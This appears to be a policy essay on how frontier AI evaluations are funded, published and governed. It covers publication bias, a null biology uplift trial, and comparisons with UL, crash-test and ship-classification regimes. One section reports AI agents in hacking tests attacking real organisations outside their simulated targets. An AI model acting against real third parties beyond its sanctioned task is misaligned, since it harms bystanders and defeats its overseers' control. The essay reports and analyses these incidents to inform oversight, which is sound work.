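Suppose evaluators test whether AI helps novices with each of 100 dangerous tasks, and it really does help with 10 of them. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when there is no effect. On average, the tests will detect 8 of the 10 real effects and give false positives for 4.5 of the other 90 tasks. If only the positive results are published, 4.5 of those 12.5 results, or 36 per cent, will be false.

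Publishing the other 87.5 results would show readers that 100 tests had produced only 12.5 positives, when chance alone would produce 5 even if AI never helped. Readers would then know to be cautious, although publication wouldn't make any of the positives more likely to be true.

Selective publication also prevents later tests from correcting the record. If evaluators repeated all 12.5 positive tests, about 6.4 real effects and 0.2 false ones would test positive again, so only about 3 per cent of the confirmed results would be false. The repeats would expose 4.3 of the 4.5 false positives, but if nobody published the failed repeats, readers would keep believing the original findings.

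A developer might do the opposite and publish only reassuring results. In the example, it would report 87.5 results, of which only 2 would be wrong. Readers would have little reason to distrust any of them, but would never learn about the 8 real dangers the tests had found.

The clearest measurements of selective publication come from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies seeking approval for a drug had to give the FDA their trial results, including unpublished ones. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only 3 were published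 in a way that matched the FDA's judgment.

A doctor who read the journals would therefore have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94 per cent. The true figure, according to the FDA's files, was 51 per cent. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them, so the study doesn't show how much of the bias came from commercial interest. The 11 misleading articles also show that publishing a result isn't enough if its authors can change what they say the trial was testing.

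Nobody could repeat this study for AI evaluations today, because there is no complete set of files to compare with the published reports. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what their reports include or leave out.

### A null result that came out

AI evaluation has at least one prominent null result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. A random half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared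 with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This is weak evidence that the models couldn't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If every test in the earlier example had such low power, more than half of the positive results would be false.

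The people with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis devised after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes very large effects unlikely for those models, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

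The study is also a good example of preregistration, in which researchers record their main question and planned analysis before they have results. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without. This difference was statistically significant, and researchers who hadn't committed to a main outcome could have presented it as their main finding.

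Preregistration still allowed changes. The team registered its detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, replaced the main statistical test with one better suited to small numbers, and cut the passing mark on one task to a fifth of the original. It made these decisions before learning which participants had used AI and disclosed them all.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, funded the study along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. A null result was also welcome news for the developers behind the Forum, so we can't tell from this case whether an alarming result would have been published as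 readily. The study wasn't done for a paying client either, so it is weak evidence of what commercial evaluators do with their null results.

### Who disclosed the accidents

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test. AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network had also acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and says its investigation found no resulting harm. The report came out about a week later, judging by the programmer Simon Willison's discussion of the incident on 5 August (Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

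AISI admitted several faults. It had deliberately given the agents internet access but hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It also wasn't monitoring the test for this kind of behaviour as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI said it planned to have METR review the incident independently. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes, and on 23 October it published a post examining why the model had acted as it did.

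AISI also had something to gain from publishing the accident, which was a discovery as well as an embarrassment. It described the agents' conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which it couldn't have said about losing a client's files.

In Irregular's tests, models had internet access by mistake. One test used a fictional company whose name matched a real website, and some models attacked that website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says a customer first disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, and the Romanian news site StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* identifies that customer as Anthropic.

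OpenAI had published an account of its case by 5 August, and Meta confirmed one of its own that week. A reporter then asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, and the company wouldn't say (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Irregular published its own account on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

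In September Google, another Irregular client, confirmed to Bloomberg that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases had the same cause and that it had told the developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Meta learned of its case that way, but the public learned of each case only as each client disclosed it, which took seven weeks in all.

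Irregular says in its summary that it timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Further down, it says the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second statement fits the dates better, since Google had not yet commented publicly in August.

The post does contain useful lessons. Irregular recommends checking before every run that a fictional name hasn't become a real web address. It also explains why ordinary security software is little help in a hacking test, where nearly everything the model does looks suspicious. Models attacked real targets in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, but Irregular doesn't say how many attacks there were. The Blaze reported that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of "marketing spin" that made several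 compromises sound like one.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure but had still given few technical details. His explanation is plausible, since the firm says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

Anthropic was more specific, reporting that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. It searched after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a different test. This is strong evidence that disclosure has public value, because one company's report led another to discover accidents that had gone unnoticed since the spring.

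Even so, Anthropic's first count was too low. It found a fourth incident in August while preparing material for METR, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Having to show its records to METR improved Anthropic's account before METR had reported anything.

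AISI disclosed its accident more fully than Irregular did. That could be because AISI is a state institute and Irregular sells tests, but AISI was also reporting a single accident on its own premises, while Irregular had four clients with announcements to make. Anthropic, a company with a great deal to lose, published before AISI did, and the American state institute has stopped publishing its research. Accidents are known at only two evaluators, which is too few to show how ownership affects disclosure, and the record leaves out any accidents that evaluators missed or kept to themselves.

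It is also unclear whether openness would have lost Irregular its business. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it, according to StartupCafe. They may have been satisfied with its response or had few other firms to choose from.

### Attention rewards drama

The pursuit of publicity, as well as profit, can lead evaluators to neglect dull findings. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, that the press and social media reward evaluators for showing that a model can do something frightening. The headline is almost as good if the model does it 1 per cent of the time as if it does it 50 per cent of the time. Developers may welcome such findings too, because a model that could help a hacker also sounds like a powerful product. Developers can encourage these findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results appear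 in the system card.

These incentives also affect nonprofits, which need donors, and state institutes, which need ministers to renew their budgets. In AISI's incident report, for example, most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and AISI asked readers to interpret them with caution, but few headlines can fit those caveats. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the accidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. If evaluators publicise only alarming results, the public may come to distrust later warnings, including real ones.

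Leicht's essay doesn't measure how often evaluators leave out dull results. AISI publishes many such results. In 2026 it released a tool for deciding when a test has run long enough, and reported with its American counterpart that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking. A body with a secure budget can afford to publish this kind of work, though we can't see what AISI chose not to publish.

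One of Leicht's proposals weakens the case for keeping evaluation in public hands. He would like evaluators to become more strictly commercial, less attached to a cause, and directed by state institutes and civil society. Such firms would have less reason to alarm people, but the institutes commissioning the work would still need attention and money, so the same bias might affect which tests they choose.

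### Contracts and advance plans

Confidentiality clauses probably keep some negative results from being published, but outsiders rarely see the contracts and can't count how many results are withheld. Terms evidently vary, because NPR found that some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Irregular says it waited for its customers out of respect for their processes, though a contract may also have required it to.

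An evaluator and a developer could agree before testing starts that the evaluator may publish null results and accidents after a fixed delay. If only one firm insisted on this, it might lose the job to a less demanding rival, so a shared standard or a law would work better. AEF-1 has already had a small effect of this kind. Besides the shortened schedule, SecureBio disclosed under that standard that it had reduced the scope of its assessment of Astra, so readers can interpret its results accordingly.

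Evaluators would still have some reasons to stay silent if confidentiality clauses were removed. METR takes no fees from developers, but it disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Someone in that position may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

Preregistration would help get null results and failed methods published. AISI already writes down most of its plan before a model arrives, so it could deposit a dated copy with a third party, sealed until the model's release. Commercial evaluators could do the same even on a two- or three-day schedule, because they would have prepared the plan beforehand. The sealed plan needn't contain the test items. After the release, anyone could check whether the evaluator had reported every test it planned and kept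 its original main outcome.

Somebody would still have to make the comparison, as Turner and colleagues did. A register also can't cover open-ended exploration, because an evaluator can't list in advance what it will try. It might make embarrassing tests harder to drop quietly, but it wouldn't prevent a faulty answer key.

Accidents need a different remedy, because nobody plans them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful events, designed to track the effects of models after deployment. The accidents at AISI and Irregular happened during testing, in some cases with models the public couldn't use, so a reporting rule limited to deployed models could have missed them.

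## How do other testing industries pay for their methods?

Organisations that test electrical goods, cars, measuring instruments and ships also rely on methods that competitors can copy, and all have found ways to pay for new ones, some with very little public money. But each arrangement depends on conditions that may not hold for frontier AI.

### Electrical goods and the UL mark

Billions of products carry the letters UL in a circle, a mark showing buyers that a testing company has checked the product against a safety standard. Three linked organisations are responsible for the mark. UL Research Institutes is a charity that studies hazards such as fires, battery failures and chemical pollutants. It controls UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit that writes safety standards. That nonprofit owns about 62 per cent of UL Solutions, which does the testing and has been listed on the New York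 Stock Exchange since 2024. All three grew out of the Underwriters Electrical Bureau, a nonprofit dating from 1894 (underwriters are insurers).

Manufacturers pay for the routine tests. UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* gives revenue of about $3.1 billion, from more than 80,000 customers. About 28 per cent came from certification tests, and another 33 per cent from ongoing services, such as factory inspections, that customers must buy to keep using the UL mark. The company made a net profit of $345 million that year.

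Developing standards doesn't pay for itself. UL Standards & Engagement develops them with outside experts, regulators, manufacturers and consumers, publishes them online and supplies them to testing companies. Its 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists $28.4 million in standards fees and $71.7 million in spending. The fees didn't cover even the $38.3 million spent directly on its programmes. Investment income of $63.5 million made up the shortfall.

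Much of the group's wealth comes from the testing business. UL Standards & Engagement raised $2.1 billion in 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2025 by selling shares in UL Solutions, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance*. The whole group had $6.55 billion in investments at the end of 2025. A 4 per cent annual return would be about $260 million, roughly three times AISI's budget, though the group could also spend it on things other than test methods.

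UL Solutions sells the use of its certification mark, so it can make money from standards that its competitors can read. It holds only about 27 American patents but some 2,000 registered trademarks outside the United States, and it pursues counterfeiters. Regulators help create demand for the mark. American workplace rules, for example, require many electrical products to be approved by a laboratory that the federal safety agency recognises, such as UL Solutions.

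Some kinds of sharing could also hurt the company's business. Its annual report lists fewer mandatory tests, a duty to accept other laboratories' results and more harmonised international standards among the risks. A manufacturer that can use one test everywhere buys less testing. This is a good reason to have a separate organisation write the standards, although in UL's case that organisation also benefits financially when the testing company does well.

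Shoppers can learn what a UL standard requires, but they don't normally learn which products failed. A product that fails doesn't get the UL mark until its maker fixes the problem.

### Crash tests paid for by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, gets its money from car insurers and their trade associations. It develops crash tests, runs many itself, and publishes its procedures and ratings, including poor ratings. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they gain when carmakers build safer cars. An insurer that funded the tests by itself would also help its competitors, so the insurers share the cost.

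In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 models it tested, all luxury or near-luxury cars, only three earned a good or acceptable rating. The insurers had reason to want this test, even though carmakers had little incentive to commission one that would embarrass most of them.

IIHS also replaces tests that have become too easy. It began rating cars on side impacts in 2003, and by 2021 nearly all new models did well, so it introduced a test with a heavier barrier and a higher speed. For some established frontal tests, it accepts results from carmakers and checks a sample, so carmakers do part of the routine testing while IIHS keeps control of the method.

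Euro NCAP, which began rating cars in 1997, has a broader set of backers, including European governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and an insurer-funded research centre. Its members pay for some tests, and carmakers can pay to have their own models tested. Independent laboratories crash the cars, but Euro NCAP writes the procedures, which anyone can download, and awards the star ratings. A carmaker that pays for a test therefore can't choose an easier one. AI developers have much more say over what their evaluators test and publish.

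### Public measurement institutes

NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain maintain the reference standards that keep a volt the same in every laboratory. Both also develop new measurement methods and publish most of what they learn. They charge for calibrating instruments, but their governments pay for most of the underlying research. Private laboratories do much of the everyday calibration, using instruments whose accuracy they can trace to a national standard.

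Gregory Tassey, an economist who spent much of his career at NIST, calls this kind of shared technical knowledge "infratechnology". It includes measurement and test methods, reference data and the technical basis for industry standards. Companies use it to develop, make and sell products, but it rarely gives any one of them an advantage, and it works best when everyone uses the same version. Tassey therefore expects companies to underinvest in it, even in industries that spend heavily on their own products.

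Much of evaluation methodology fits this description, especially statistical procedures, software and rules for reporting results. Test items don't, because publication spoils them.

NIST has commissioned many studies of what its work was worth to industry, and they have often estimated benefits several times greater than the costs. But researchers have to guess what companies would have done without NIST, and an agency that chooses which of its own programmes to study may choose the successful ones. A high return on past work also doesn't show that the next project would be worth its cost.

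National measurement institutes find errors in their methods by having several institutes measure the same object or quantity. An international database shows how far apart their results were, so an institute with an inaccurate method can't easily hide it. The international network of AI institutes could do something similar by having its members test the same model separately and publishing all the results.

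### Ship classification

Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them. Marine insurers founded DNV, one of the largest, in 1864, and a Norwegian foundation now owns it. DNV has said for years that it spends about 5 per cent of its revenue on research and development. It chose what to count as research and development, and it also works in energy and software, so the figure can't show how much of that goes to ship inspection.

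Shipyards and shipowners pay the fees of DNV, a classification society. Insurers, lenders and the states that register ships generally require them to use such a society. But they can choose which one, and an owner who finds one too strict can look for a more lenient one. The leading societies have limited this by agreeing on common minimum requirements and rules for ships that switch.

The societies publish their rules, but detailed inspection reports usually go to the shipowner. Outsiders still learn about some failures because port authorities inspect foreign ships themselves, detain the dangerous ones and publish each society's detention record. As with the FDA's files on drug trials, an organization other than the firm with an interest in hiding failures keeps the record of them.

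| | Who develops the method | Who pays for it | Who runs routine tests | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical goods | UL's charity and standards body, with outside experts | Standards fees, investments and share sales | UL Solutions and its competitors | Standards, but not usually failures |
| Car crashes | IIHS; Euro NCAP | Insurers; in Europe also governments, motoring clubs and others | IIHS, independent laboratories and some carmakers | Procedures and ratings, including poor ones |
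| Measurement | NIST; National Physical Laboratory | Mostly governments | Mostly private calibration laboratories | Methods and differences between institutes |
| Ships | Classification societies such as DNV | Fees from shipyards and shipowners | The same societies | Rules and port detentions |

### Which of these arrangements could work for frontier AI?

Private organisations can evidently pay for test methods over long periods, but the private examples have a wealthy parent body, a group of insurers with a shared interest, or customers who have to buy the service. Some have more than one of these.

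No frontier evaluator has an endowment like UL's. UL built a testing business over 130 years before selling shares in it. Apollo Research has instead taken on investors, so future profits from its tests won't automatically pay for public research. A donor could endow an evaluator now, and grants such as the one Epoch received could be a start. But the endowment would have to be very large to keep replacing tests that stop being useful in little more than a year, whereas IIHS used its original side crash test for 18 years.

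The small number of developers makes it harder to rely on fees. A new $8 million method would cost $100 per customer if split evenly among UL Solutions' 80,000 customers, but $1.6 million each if split among five developers. Large developers could easily afford that, but dependence on so few clients is a bigger problem. An evaluator with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, so each client has a great deal of influence over which methods the evaluator develops, whereas UL can lose a typical customer with little effect on its income.

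Insurers would pay for better tests only if they expected to pay for the damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude some AI risks from their policies. It recommends that governments settle these requests quickly and require frontier developers that bid for public contracts to have explicit insurance for such risks. One of its contributors works for UL Solutions and two work for AI Underwriting Company, though they weren't speaking for their employers. People in both testing and insurance see at least a possible market.

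Such insurance would still leave a gap for the most severe disasters. An insurer that has agreed to pay up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. It would want tests that make claims less likely, but it would have no financial reason to care how far the damage went beyond its limit. It also wouldn't pay for harms that no court would blame on the developer. Car insurers can use records of millions of crashes to judge which tests are worth buying, while AI insurers have very few serious incidents to learn from.

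Regulation could create customers who have to buy tests, as it does for UL Solutions and DNV. The voluntary White House accord doesn't guarantee evaluators an income. Developers release and update models frequently, so a legal requirement to test them could produce the kind of repeat business that provides a third of UL Solutions' revenue. Whether evaluators spent that income on better methods would depend on who owned the evaluators and what the rules required.

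Public measurement institutes depend only on continued government funding, not on any of these conditions. Of the four arrangements, this is the easiest to set up quickly for frontier AI. But NIST's AI centre shows that a government can found such an institute without giving it the resources it needs.

### Who runs the tests in nine other regimes

The four cases are well-known successes, and someone else could have picked different ones. Stein and colleagues chose their cases more systematically. They started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation (judged by patents), and picked a typical product or security system from each.

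This produced nine regimes, eight American and one European. They cover airworthiness, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, ratings of financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, the researchers recorded who develops the audit, who collects evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors.

They also rated each regime as low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality: harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. The table shows these four ratings as 1, 2 or 3, with the unweighted average, for the seven regimes where they also estimated public staffing. The last column shows how many public employees each regime would have if its industry were worth $25 billion a year,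 the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Regime | Harm | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitivity | Average | Public staff, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 250–400 |
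| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Under 30 |
| Securities ratings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies play a larger role in auditing where criticality is high and a few firms dominate the market. In aviation, they are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies mainly check the auditors. Radio devices come in far more models than airliners do, so a public body would struggle to test them all.

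The pattern is plausible, but the ratings are crude. The researchers measured uncertainty partly by the length of international standards, and harm by the closest entry in a national risk register. For medical software, that entry was an accident involving dangerous goods. Sensitivity alone also doesn't predict public involvement very well. Radio devices get the highest sensitivity rating because export controls apply to them, although the paper's main text calls the information less sensitive. Medical devices get the lowest rating but still have a strong public regulator.

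Frontier AI's place in this comparison is also unclear. Stein and colleagues give it an average score between 1.7 and 2.86 across all seven factors, depending on how the industry and its risks develop. Company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. The comparison therefore can't settle whether governments should treat AI evaluation like accounting or like nuclear security until readers decide how dangerous they think the models are.

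If the risks turn out to be high, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmark tests under public supervision. A large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public employees for this. They also suggest funding state institutes and outside evaluators with a mix of public money and industry fees, and advise evaluators to develop tests on open models and share their methods.

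These recommendations are mostly about who should run evaluations, not who should invent the methods. The study records who "develops" each audit, but only in the sense of who sets and changes the rules. A regulator can require a test that a company or university invented, and the study doesn't trace who paid for the research. Even for nuclear cybersecurity, where public bodies judge the results, the study found that every type of auditor helped develop the audits, and it predicts the same for AI.

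The study also didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works. It assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, so it shows what governments tend to do, which may not be what they should do.

The paper's most useful evidence on methods is about how they spread. In fields including aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies used what they learned from continued access to companies' information to write more standardized guidelines. Over time, this let private auditors take over some of the work. Companies shared what they knew more readily when doing so also served their own interests, as in telecommunications. When it didn't, they sometimes withheld information. The paper's examples are oil companies, with their research on climate change, and Enron's auditors.

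Regulators can also hand over too much work. In the United States, they had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to the company's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

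## Should the state do this work itself or pay others to do it?

Governments pay for most roads, but private contractors usually build them. Evaluation methodology could work the same way. Even if private firms invest far too little in it, that only shows a need for public money, which a government could spend on its own testers, on contractors or on grants. It could also make developers pay, or require them to disclose more of what they already know.

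Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of getting an evaluation developed.

| Approach | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state institute develops it | Keeps secrets safe, can use classified information, needs no money from developers | Expensive, and does nothing to build up outside suppliers |
| The institute and contractors develop it together | Adds specialist knowledge while officials keep control | Expensive, and takes a lot of coordination |
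| Outside teams develop it with grants | Several teams can try unusual ideas and check each other's work | Officials may not be able to judge the quality, and the public has less say |
| Developers do it themselves | Expertise and low cost | Conflict of interest, and little outside control over quality |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already develops tests with its own staff, hires contractors to build simulated networks, and gives money to METR. In April 2025 it also announced 20 Systemic Safety Grants for work on resilience to AI. So the argument about AISI is over how much of the work its own employees should do.

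### Who could build a test, and who should

Thurnherr and colleagues sort evaluations in two steps. They first ask who could build a given test, which depends on how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how much access to the model it requires and how much it costs. For example, a university team without security clearance could not build a test that relies on secret intelligence about weapons.

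They then choose among the remaining builders. Speed matters most when serious harm could come soon and nobody has an adequate test yet. Independence also matters, because a company that profits from a reassuring result has a reason to design an easy test. But they would accept a builder with a conflict of interest if officials could tell whether its test worked, for example because the builder had documented it fully or other researchers had replicated it.

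Two of their examples concern biological weapons. One is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for developing an advanced weapon. Its designers may need classified information, and they need very deep access to the model to try a wide range of attacks on its safeguards. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that a state institute should develop this test itself, with help from the government's own weapons experts.

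In the other example, the question is whether a model could help someone by explaining information that is already public. A human uplift study can answer this without classified material or special access. They would have the government fund several outside teams, because few people know how to design such a study and a model might help in many different ways. They also suggest that the government might require developers to build tests that others can verify.

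They expect uplift studies to be relatively cheap, which looks optimistic. The laboratory trial described earlier had no government grant, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A trial large enough to settle the question would cost much more, and it isn't clear who would pay for it.

Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, because much of the work on biological risk can use harmless proxies. Classified knowledge is therefore a good reason to have some testers inside government, but probably not hundreds.

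They also recommend grants for hacking tests that require only the access to a model that an ordinary customer has. With The Last Ones, AISI instead decided what it wanted and paid a contractor to help build it. An independent team with a grant might have built something better, or another range for training people.

The criteria have no weights, so two officials could agree on all the facts and still choose different builders. The memo's contributors include employees of AISI, Apollo and SecureBio, each of which could expect work or money under at least one approach. But none would gain from every recommendation, and the memo doesn't consistently favour one kind of supplier.

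### An office that builds nothing

*Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a federal office that would commission tests from others and build none itself. The office would be called TELOS, short for Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science.

TELOS would start with three months of workshops to pick five important problems. Its programme managers would then invite bids to build and maintain a test for each, and would also consider unsolicited ideas from researchers. TELOS would endorse the tests and host public leaderboards. It could also support existing benchmarks. Such support might have helped the maintainers of Inspect Evals, who had to ask for donations.

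By IFP's rough estimates, a one-year pilot would cost $50 million. Half would pay for the five tests, at $5 million each. The other half would pay for about ten programme managers, the workshops and outside experts, so commissioning the tests would cost as much as building them. To show that tests are expensive, IFP cites one that took 3,000 hours of work, which it values at nearly $1 million, or more than $300 an hour.

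High overheads don't necessarily make commissioning a bad choice. In the earlier example, investing *I* was worth 20√*I* to society. An institute that invested 100 and published everything would create value of 200. A commissioning office that spent half the same budget on overheads would invest only 50, but if it published everything it would still create about 141. The institute would do better only if more than 71 per cent of the possible value of its work reached society. This comparison favours the institute, because it assumes the institute has no overheads.

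TELOS is a less obvious template for safety testing than for science. IFP mainly wants to speed up useful research, such as predicting which drugs will succeed in clinical trials. It would judge the pilot partly by whether leading developers adopted the tests and made early progress on them. But progress on a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would mean the model had become more dangerous. Attackers could use a public leaderboard to choose a model, and developers might even compete for the top score. A safety version of TELOS would need private test items and a different measure of success, such as whether the results changed anyone's decision to release a model.

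Governments can also offer prizes, which cost little if nobody succeeds. According to IFP, Humanity's Last Exam attracted about a thousand contributors with a prize pool of $500,000. Prizes work well when judges can check an entry quickly, as with hard exam questions or mistakes in a published benchmark. A bounty for each proven mistake might have exposed the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro sooner. Prizes are a poor fit for threat research because nobody can describe the winning entry in advance. A team that spent a year showing that a suspected danger wasn't real would probably win nothing.

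### A pool that developers pay into

Developers could also pay for outside evaluations without choosing the evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. After a set period, each evaluator would have to move to another company's models. Evaluators could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

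They estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each company. But they apply the rate to companies' total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and only part of that goes to general-purpose AI. A developer that rents its computers would also contribute very little, however powerful its models. The fund would need a different formula to charge such a developer fairly.

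The pool would make evaluators much less dependent on individual clients, because an evaluator that annoyed one developer could still get work from the fund. But the plan does less for methodology, because Koivula and Tlaie want the money to pay for assessments. They would have the fund approve a set of methods and update it as the technology advances, but they don't say who would pay to invent new ones. Rotation could make inventing them harder, since a new evaluator has to learn how to get the best performance out of a company's models.

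The fund could reserve part of its income for published research. If five developers paid an average of $30 million each, a fifth of the $150 million total would be $30 million, three times the annual budget of the US government's institute.

However, contributions would be voluntary, and Koivula and Tlaie hope that the developers' Frontier Model Forum will provide the initial funding. Each developer would benefit from a trusted system even if only its competitors paid for it, and any contributor could stop paying if it disliked the results. Car insurers have kept funding their pool because they lose money when people crash, whereas developers don't yet pay for most of the harm their models might cause. A government could make contributions compulsory, but that would be a tax, and someone would still have to decide whether public employees or private organisations should spend it.

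### Requiring disclosure

A cheaper option is to make better use of work that developers have already done. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest requiring developers to publish reports on the evaluations they develop or run, without details that would reveal trade secrets or endanger the public, and to give officials a fuller version. They also suggest that developers could be required to register some safety tests in advance.

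Disclosure would save evaluators from repeating each other's work and show officials which dangers nobody had tested for. But it wouldn't produce the missing tests, and it could discourage developers from building new ones if competitors could use the methods immediately. A government that relied on disclosure alone would have to accept whatever tests developers chose to create.

Disclosure is easier to justify as a condition of public funding. A contractor can't complain that it has lost the reward for inventing a method if the government paid for the invention. The condition should apply to state institutes too, because they don't always publish what they learn.

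### Why keep testers on the public payroll?

A government that pays others to develop evaluations still has to know what to ask for. AISI's contract for simulated networks, for example, banned the supplier from trying the tasks on any model that would log them. Officials who had never tested a model might easily have left out that condition and paid almost £1 million for tasks that could have leaked before anyone used them.

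A grant-maker can read a finished report and ask outside experts about it, but many of those experts work for evaluators that also want grants. Officials who run tests themselves can more easily notice when an evaluator has made a half-hearted attempt at elicitation. Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators would need government supervisors with the same skill. Ten programme managers might have enough skill at first, but they could fall behind quickly if they never tested anything.

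Government staff can also give ministers warnings that a commercial evaluator hoping for more work from developers might hesitate to put in writing. In November 2026 AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted another of the letter's warnings to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

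A public institute doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, and it may last longer than a contract or a grant. DSIT published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* in 2023 under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, and the institute has outlived that government. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget included an additional £120 million for AISI. Spread evenly over three years, this would raise its budget from £66 million a year to £106 million.

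Some companies want state institutes to have more money. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to increase funding for their institute. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, notes in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked the government to give AISI more. Developers get free tests and advice from these institutes, so their support is good evidence that the work is useful to them, but weaker evidence that it protects everyone else.

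Publicly funded work can still use developers' resources. The same budget set aside £165 million for a biosecurity programme, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. If the companies provide the full amount, their contribution will be larger than the government's, at least when valued at the prices they charge. This programme is separate from AISI, but developers also give AISI free access to models for testing.

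Government institutes have to recruit technical staff for less than industry pays, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top people anyway. People may take a pay cut because they believe in the work or want to see unreleased models. If others won't, a government can still hire them through a contractor. The American centre has lost staff, although low pay is only one possible reason.

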